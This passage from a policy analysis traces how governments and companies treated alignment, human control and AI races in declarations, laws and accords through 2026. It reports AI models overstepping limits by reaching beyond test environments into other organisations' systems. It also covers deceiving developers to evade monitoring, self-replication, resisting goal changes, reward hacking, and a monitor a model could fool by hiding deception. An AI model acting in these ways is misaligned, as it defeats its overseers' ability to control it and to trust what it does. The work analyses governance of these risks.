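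The edited clause then appeared in a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the State Department invited other countries to endorse in 2023. The declaration lists disengaging or deactivating systems that show "unintended behavior" as a safeguard. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That clause had been removed by November, and the declaration gives no reason.

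### Strategies for winning

Governments discuss competition much more openly in their national AI strategies than in their principles. China's 2017 development plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and sets a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Britain's 2021 strategy is a ten-year plan to remain a "global AI superpower". The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It compares this to the space race and says the winner will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

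The plan recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and government testing of the most capable models for national security risks. A government could in theory run such a race and still support Asilomar's principle 5, which only opposes cutting corners on safety. But the plan also asks federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. If officials believe the country is in a race it must not lose, they will consider more rules unnecessary, including some about safety.

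Texts that warn against racing, such as the Beijing AI Principles and the EU expert group's guidelines, mostly come from bodies without a national programme to defend. Another example is Hibbard's objection that Asilomar's principle on weapons overlooked economic and political races. He feared that once people could buy technology to enhance their brains, an economic race would turn unequal wealth into unequal intelligence and might eventually split humanity into several species. He extrapolated his concern about political races from the American campaigns of 2012 and 2016, which used voter data in new ways, and from free internet services that earn money by persuading people.

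Hibbard's objection identifies a real gap. Countries can agree not to build a particular weapon, but the strategies treat economic competition in AI as a reason to go faster, and a clause on weapons doesn't change that. It is less clear what a principle against economic races would forbid. Rivalry between companies also makes products cheaper and better, and Hibbard gives no test for distinguishing this rivalry from the kind he feared. He proposed disclosure instead of a ban and predicted that many people would object to the loss of "competitive advantage", a prediction that the Action Plan of 2025 supports.

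### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The two countries with the most at stake have made several statements about human control of military AI since 2024, but the more ambitious ones are less well documented.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, and both governments' written accounts of the meeting include the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is not legally binding, and it covers only the decision itself, not the software that might be used to warn a president of incoming missiles. In a 2022 policy review, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing that decision as well as carrying it out.

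During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he told Donald Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to a Chinese government account reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published the next day, is the better guide to what both sides agreed. Its seventh item establishes an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list doesn't mention human control of weapons or restraint in developing AI. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which might do more to prevent an accidental war than a principle would.

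The broadest claim was made orally by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him giving a second version, in which the rule applies to "major" military actions and operations. That version is much narrower, because a drone strike on a single truck is a military decision but hardly a major operation. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Unless a text appears, the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons is the most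 that both governments have accepted in writing.

### Is strategy the reason?

Bessent also said such an agreement was possible because it had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. He was probably right about the first point. Two countries can each keep a human in charge of major operations and still race as hard as before, while a promise not to race would require both to give something up at once. Trump's other remarks fit this explanation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports on the meeting at which, by Bessent's account, Trump accepted human control.

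If governments leave out race avoidance because it conflicts with their strategies, the states with the most advanced programmes should resist including it most. That is largely what happened in Geneva. The four governments that refused "human control" in 2019 all had large militaries and money to spend on autonomy, and most of those that pushed for it did not. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, which would have let it keep competing.

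A UN General Assembly vote provides some evidence against this explanation. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that expresses concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", with 152 states in favour and four against. The United States voted for it, so a government with a strategy for military leadership can accept the phrase. But the resolution mainly requested a report on states' views, and a state can worry about an arms race without promising to avoid one. Even so, China abstained, and Russia and India voted against it. Because the Assembly decides by majority, the objectors could not remove the phrase as they could in Geneva.

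A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that most government lists come from ministries or organisations that deal with the economy, while other bodies handle weapons. The Council of Europe's founding statute even excludes national defence from its work. This is enough to explain why a civilian list would lack a clause on autonomous weapons, whatever the country's strategy. It does not explain the missing clause on cutting corners, because those ministries do deal with the safety of commercial AI.

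A conflict with national strategy is the best available explanation for why the United States and China omit a clause against racing, though no published minutes show an official removing one for that reason. For other governments, it is more likely that nobody proposed one. Most have no laboratory that could plausibly win a race to AGI, so they would give up very little by promising not to sacrifice safety in one, and the smaller ones would gain if the leading countries made the same promise. Yet dozens of them adopted the OECD's principles, which have no such clause, and some wrote strategies mainly because other countries had them.

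## How did alignment and loss of control return after 2023, and where did they fade again?

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI systems might not act as people intend. In February 2025, many of the same governments signed a new summit statement that left out this warning. A year later, most of them signed another statement without it, along with dozens of countries that had not been at the first meeting. Over the same years, companies addressed alignment and loss of control in more detail than ever in their safety commitments, which are promises to test their most capable models and hold back any that prove too dangerous.

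### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Officials who had thought of AI as software for sorting loan applications could now ask one program to draft a speech, write code or explain a virus. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023.

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published the letter that quoted the Asilomar principles and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter contained all three ideas. Its signatories described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could reliably control, and they wanted researchers to concentrate on making existing systems safer, easier to understand and "aligned". They also wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree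 to one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention alignment, control or AI races. This probably made it easier to sign, since people could support it whether they worried about misaligned AI or about terrorists using chatbots. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed, although their companies were building advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, also signed.

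The British government reacted fastest. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei that month, and in June his government chose Ian Hogarth to chair a £100 million taskforce on advanced models. Hogarth, an investor, had argued in the Financial Times in April that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and should slow down. Bengio and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, joined the taskforce's advisory board. In Washington, Bengio, Amodei and Stuart Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee in July.

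This access means that the officials drafting the later documents had met people who held these views, which may not have been true of the officials who drafted many of the 2019 lists. It does not prove that safety researchers wrote any sentence that governments later signed.

### "Alignment with human intent"

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available.

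The resulting text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), uses different language for ordinary and frontier AI. For systems already used in housing, employment and the courts, the signatories listed familiar principles such as fairness, privacy and "appropriate human oversight". For frontier models, they warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

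The Bletchley Declaration referred to human "intent", whereas the Asilomar principle had referred to human values. Governments that disagree about values can still want an AI system to do what its operator meant, so the new wording was easier to accept. It was also narrower, because a system that faithfully carries out a dictator's intentions is aligned in this sense.

The declaration also used softer wording on control, referring only to "issues of control" although one of the summit's sessions was about "loss of control". It mentions alignment as a source of risk but doesn't require anyone to achieve it. The governments promised to identify risks, develop policies based on them and meet again, but they made no promise to avoid a race. The closest they came to that subject was a reference to "the acceleration of investment in technology".

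On the second day, a smaller group went further than the declaration. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU joined ten companies (counting Google and its laboratory DeepMind separately) in a statement on testing models. China had signed the declaration but was not part of this group.

Two days before the summit, the G7, under Japan's presidency, had issued the Hiroshima principles, eleven guidelines for organisations that build advanced AI, together with a code of conduct. The principles build on the OECD's 2019 principles and, like them, have no clause on alignment. They cover testing, security, incident reporting, labels for AI-made content and the protection of personal data. However, the code of conduct lists the possibility that models might copy themselves or train other models among the risks companies should examine.

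That item came almost unchanged from voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained in July 2023. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), fifteen American companies made those commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them the next year. The European Union then used both the G7's phrase on self-copying models and Bletchley's "alignment with human intent" in a recital of its 2024 AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Drafters' habit of copying one another had helped to keep these ideas out of lists before 2023, but now it helped to bring them in, because heads of government had already signed the words and an official who proposed them no longer had to argue that they weren't science fiction.

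### Promises about the most capable models

In September 2023 Anthropic published a new kind of company policy based on thresholds, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within eight months. A company picks a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to outside servers and staying there. It designs tests to show whether a model is getting close to that ability, and decides in advance how to respond if one is, from tightening security to not releasing the model. It then repeats the tests as its models improve. It's hard to imagine a model failing the principle that AI should benefit humanity in the way it can fail one of these tests.

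South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and used it to spread the practice. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the following summit, in France, and to define which risks it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that threshold.

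The commitments mention neither alignment nor loss of control, and they let each company choose which severe risks to examine. But the promise to stop is stronger than anything in the companies' earlier principles except OpenAI's charter. Its weakness is that each company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold.

The governments' text from Seoul is more specific about machines. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. This clause is better than Bletchley's because testers can look for the behaviour it describes. The word "propensity" also matters because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to, and alignment concerns the inclination. China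 had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement.

The ministers also agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would be severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for the summit in France.

### What Paris and New Delhi left out

France hosted the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and the summit's statement doesn't mention thresholds. The version that EU governments received three days beforehand, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers access to AI, jobs, energy and a platform for public-interest projects. In one short paragraph on safety, the participants praise the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The text doesn't mention alignment, human control or races. A footnote limits the statement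 to civil uses, which would explain the lack of a clause on weapons but not the other omissions.

In an earlier, firmer draft, the participants "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress" that companies made on their promises, according to *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025). The drafters also dropped mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. These are removals in the strict sense, but they removed the means of checking on the companies' commitments, not any of the three ideas, which appear in no published draft.

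The drafters gave up on monitoring at least eleven days before the summit opened, so last-minute American objections cannot explain the cut. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft dated 30 January that already has the weaker verb "note". The French organisers may have been anticipating American objections, since Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January. But they also had their own views about the risks. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

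France also wanted money for its AI industry. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* observes that the summit's breadth made consensus harder but helped attract investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, organisations that wanted to present company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city, and discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio, who had led the report, that it was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 pages.

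Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the statement. The United States and Britain refused, for reasons CSIS describes as very different. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Before the summit, Transformer had questioned whether the new American administration would sign a text with so much emphasis on diversity and inclusivity. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, told the publication that signing a similar final text would not be in the administration's interests, and that if the United States declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Britain may therefore have meant its complaint and also found it a convenient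 reason to side with the United States.

Safety specialists were scathing about the text. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Russell called the text's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The organisers could have answered that most of the countries attending had no frontier laboratory and had good reason to care more about jobs, electricity and access. That is a fair defence of including the new subjects, but covering the old ones as well would have taken only two or three sentences.

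India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the summits' focus had moved from existential risk at Bletchley to the effects of AI on people's lives. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the UN's fund for agricultural development as endorsers of the declaration. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran.

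One sentence in the New Delhi declaration resembles one from Bletchley, but its wording is milder. In 2023 the signatories affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later text never uses the words "risk" or "safety", and endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" instead. It contains none of the three ideas, even in the weak sense.

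The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that delegations received on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, so those ideas were not removed in last-minute negotiations. An earlier version must have existed, and it might have included them.

The American delegation was content this time. Michael Kratsios, who led it, told the summit that Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among Kratsios's themes. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from the American signature that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.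 A simpler reading is that the declaration imposes no obligations, since every clause on a joint project describes it as voluntary, non-binding or merely a resource. The United States and Iran both signed it, and a text acceptable to both was unlikely to require much more.

The companies' promises also changed from those made at Seoul, which were about when to stop. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes as voluntary, are about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Both are useful, but neither requires a company to slow down.

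### From promise to legal duty

While the summits turned to other topics, two sets of lawmakers turned the companies' promises into legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Its safety chapter requires them always to examine four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

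The code names a model's "misalignment with human intent or values" as one cause of loss of control, so it covers both Bletchley's version of the idea and Asilomar's. It also lists a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the tendencies that developers should consider. Six years earlier, an EU expert group had cut its footnote on how a machine might lose its alignment. The drafting procedure had changed since then. Independent experts, including Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the code after several rounds of comments from about a thousand participants, who could object to a sentence but not veto it. The chairs were also writing for a few companies at the frontier, so their clauses did not have to apply to simpler systems such as spam filters.

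Most of the leading Western developers signed. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety, declining those on transparency and copyright. xAI's choice suggests that companies did not find talk of losing control of AI especially objectionable.

In California, state senator Scott Wiener first proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's lighter bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. One of these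 kinds is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Developers must also report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to a million dollars, which is a small sum for these companies.

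The same legislature had endorsed the whole Asilomar list in 2018 without binding anybody. SB 53 kept control but left out alignment. Alignment is hard to put into law partly because a prosecutor cannot easily prove what goals a model has, but can prove that it deceived its developer. The law covers the symptoms of misalignment without having to settle whose values the model should have. It is weaker than the vetoed bill in one important respect, because a developer must report losing control of a model but need not have an off switch.

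### What scientists and campaigners asked for

Outside government, demands became more ambitious as the summit texts became vaguer. In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from rival American and Chinese institutions. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of that meeting, divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are running. It places alignment in the second group, along with specifying what a system should do, and puts monitoring, overriding and shutting down systems in the third. It calls for research rather than restraint, and responds to racing between competitors by identifying safety research they could share without helping one another win, much as airlines share information about accidents.

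The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. The call does not specify the limits, but its organisers gave examples, including autonomous weapons and self-replicating systems. Another example would prohibit any system that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of it. The organisers took this from the termination obligation in The Public Voice's 2018 guidelines, the clause the OECD had not adopted. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

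A month later the Future of Life Institute published its call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The very short text does not mention alignment, but a prohibition would end the race rather than moderate it. As far as the published record shows, nobody at Asilomar had put such a demand to the vote. It would presumably have failed, because several participants ran laboratories.

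### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed at Seoul but did not sign this accord. The accord's title overstates its content. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

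Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to. The company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that any problems are fixed.

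A document signed by an American president therefore names alignment. The four layers don't specify what models should be aligned with, and in most of the listed areas the usual worry is a malicious user. Still, the word is broad enough to cover the strong sense, particularly because the monitoring begins during training, when a model may acquire the wrong goals.

The accord doesn't name loss of control, and its four layers contain no duty to be able to shut a model down. Yet according to Webindia123, the meeting followed suggestions from the companies' leaders that they should slow the development of frontier AI "or risk losing control". The clause on hacking covers one way that could happen. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their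 test environments. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. These specific, embarrassing failures seem to have prompted a clause when the general concern about losing control had not.

The audits are the main novelty, but their standard is loose. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. Suppose a laboratory installs a program that scans its model's output every night for signs of deception. An auditor can confirm that the program ran every night and that somebody read the results, but the Accord does not clearly require anyone to check whether the program would catch a model that had learned to hide its deception.

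The Accord had no dates until December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports the deadlines the companies then agreed with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises. But the auditors are due to be hired a month before the minimum standards are due, each company sets its own standards, and the audits have no completion deadline.

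None of this is legally binding. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. California, where most of the six have their headquarters, had already gone further on loss of control.

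| Text | Host or drafter | Value alignment | Human control | Avoiding a race to develop AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima principles and code, 2023 | G7, under Japan | Absent | Narrowed to testing for self-copying | Absent |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Britain | Kept, as a risk | Kept, as a risk | Absent |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Narrowed to a propensity to evade oversight | Kept | Absent |
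| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | South Korea and Britain, with 16 companies | Absent | Kept, on a generous reading | Narrowed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | France, with India | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent experts, for the Commission | Kept | Kept | Absent |
| SB 53, 2025 | California's legislature | Absent | Kept | Absent |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | India | Absent | Absent | Absent |
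| White House Accord, 2026 | The White House and six companies | Kept, for monitoring | Narrowed to unintended access | Absent |

The last column is nearly empty, even where the other two are full. The Seoul commitments are a partial exception, because a company that keeps its promise to stop will sometimes have to let a rival overtake it. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. One company can defend that clause quite easily, since stopping alone may achieve little, but if every company adopted it, the least careful would set the standard for the rest.

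Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Days after signing it, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The Accord does commit the companies to meet regularly and to update their safety standards as models improve. Asilomar's principle on corner-cutting also relied on developers cooperating, so these meetings could eventually help prevent corner-cutting, if competition law lets rivals agree there to slow down.

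## Did the split between AI ethics and AI safety researchers shape the lists, and was leaving the ideas out justified?

Researchers who study the harm AI might do mostly belong to one of two communities. Those in AI ethics concentrate on harm from existing systems, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the misuse of personal data, while those in AI safety concentrate on what far more capable systems might do if people could not control them. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, had believed only months earlier that the two names meant roughly the same thing, but then learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, finds the remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

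Fairness, transparency and accountability, the ethics community's subjects, fill most of the lists. Value alignment, loss of control and races between developers are the safety community's subjects, so one might suspect that ethics researchers wrote the lists and left out ideas they disliked.

### How the communities formed

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned their worries into engineering problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the job, and supervising a system whose work people can't easily check. Many safety researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, or from its offshoot longtermism,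 which gives great weight to people not yet born.

AI ethics draws on critical theory and the social study of technology. If software used in parole decisions treats black prisoners unfairly, a safety researcher will probably ask whether its designers gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask who decided to score prisoners at all, and whose arrest records the designers used.

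The communities also publish in different places. Two AI ethics conferences began in 2018, one on AI, ethics and society (AIES) and one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, and much new safety work appears in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem and so escaped academia's drawbacks, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

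Different donors funded AI ethics and AI safety research. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to safety research. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started another large fund in 2022, but it closed after his exchange went bankrupt. Governments have since become major funders of safety research, and *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that they overtook philanthropy around 2023. Ethics researchers have relied more on traditional foundations. DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, started with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others.

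### How far apart are they?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and her colleagues examine four activities that hold the safety community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a reading group, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. They conclude that members share moral convictions as well as methods, and carry both into companies and policy organisations. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds that roughly a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from the safety field, so readers could mistake the field's views for the consensus among experts.

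The study deliberately excludes other communities, so it can't show that safety researchers are more closed than ethicists or physicists. Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, reports more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these contained keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. 16.9% of safety researchers and ethicists could reach one another within five co-author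 links, compared with the 21.5% they expected by chance.

The divide is real but less stark than these figures suggest. About half of the authors (51%) had used keywords from both fields. The separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) yield exactly 83.1% if one counts only ties between people who each belong to a single side, so Roytburg and Miller probably left the mixed authors out or assigned each to a side. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller stress as a sign of how few people connect them. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics.

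Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of the papers instead. They collected 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on safety, used a computer to compare the words in titles and abstracts, and labelled each paper by the risks it covered. Only ethics researchers wrote about people with no way to challenge an automated decision or about management by algorithm at work, while only safety researchers wrote about self-improving agents or outsiders who tamper with the reward signals an agent learns from. Both communities worked on opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Some ethics papers dealt with systems that encode human values incorrectly, which is close to alignment under another name. The abstracts grew more alike over time, mainly because safety abstracts came to resemble ethics abstracts, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that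 AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more similar.

### Did the split reach the lists?

Most of this evidence is too late to explain lists from 2016 to 2019. The co-authorship data begin in 2020, and the two communities got on better in earlier years than their later quarrels suggest. The chairs of the first AIES conference, in 2018, included Francesca Rossi, who had helped organise Asilomar, and Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

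Scholars' concern about existential risk did not divide by discipline either. A discourse analysis of 81 articles and books on the ethics of AGI, drawn from an engineering database and a philosophy database, found that engineers and scientists treated existential risk as the central issue, as did philosophers and scholars in related fields. Engineers and scientists wanted technical experts to have a larger role in decisions, while the philosophers' group favoured public participation and doubted that anybody was yet an expert on AGI. But the author had searched for terms such as "superintelligence", and scholars who thought the whole subject a distraction would rarely have written papers that used them.

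The split probably affected the lists mainly through who was invited to work on them. Many safety researchers attended Asilomar, but few were in the OECD's expert group, where a privacy advocate had a text ready. Only one drafting dispute over AGI has several published accounts. It took place inside the EU's expert group, and the disagreement was between academics. Researchers who later merged the lists sorted the principles into categories from medical ethics, none of which covered a machine's goals. People proposed the clauses they knew, so none of this required hostility.

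Roytburg and Miller see the division in later documents too. They write that UNESCO's Recommendation does not engage with long-term catastrophe, which is broadly right. Their claim that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias is too strong, since the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* has a section on it.

### The case for leaving the ideas out

The most common reason for omitting catastrophic risk was that it was speculative. Floridi thought truly intelligent machines utterly implausible, and a drafter who agreed would not include a clause about them. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers define dangerous AI by whether it becomes conscious, and few consider who owns the infrastructure or how politics might intervene. These are fair criticisms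 of those papers, but the review is a poor test of the case for alignment because it excluded preprints, where much technical safety research appears.

Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but object to AGI as the sole focus. In their view, people who treat AGI as inevitable present a choice as a fact, and then debate only how to align it. They also distrust the longtermist calculation in which a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future lives, outweighs any harm to people alive today. They object that the 1% comes from expert opinions about something without precedent, and that the calculation leaves out human dignity because nobody can quantify it.

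That is a strong objection to longtermism and to one Asilomar principle, which calls for efforts "commensurate with" a risk's expected impact. It is weaker against the clauses on alignment and control, which involve no such multiplication. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public, because he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough.

The question of whose values AI should follow is harder to dismiss. As Roytburg and Miller describe the ethicists' view, alignment means asking whose interests an objective represents, and a clause about "human values" lets a developer skip that question. But most lists include fairness, which raises the same difficulty.

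In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. But Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers not attempt AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. That is more demanding than almost anything in the lists, and a government that followed this advice would have little need for a clause on aligning superintelligence.

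Critics also thought the talk of catastrophe suited powerful companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists ways it might help them: advertising their products as powerful, attracting investment, giving executives a larger say in policy, and letting them call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell. Loi and colleagues add that superintelligence doesn't threaten a company's current business model, because profits are safe if it stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

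The argument that catastrophic risk is a convenient subject for companies doesn't fit the 2018 lists well, because neither Google nor Microsoft included it in its principles. OpenAI did write about AGI, but it also promised to stop competing in certain circumstances, which was not obviously good for business.

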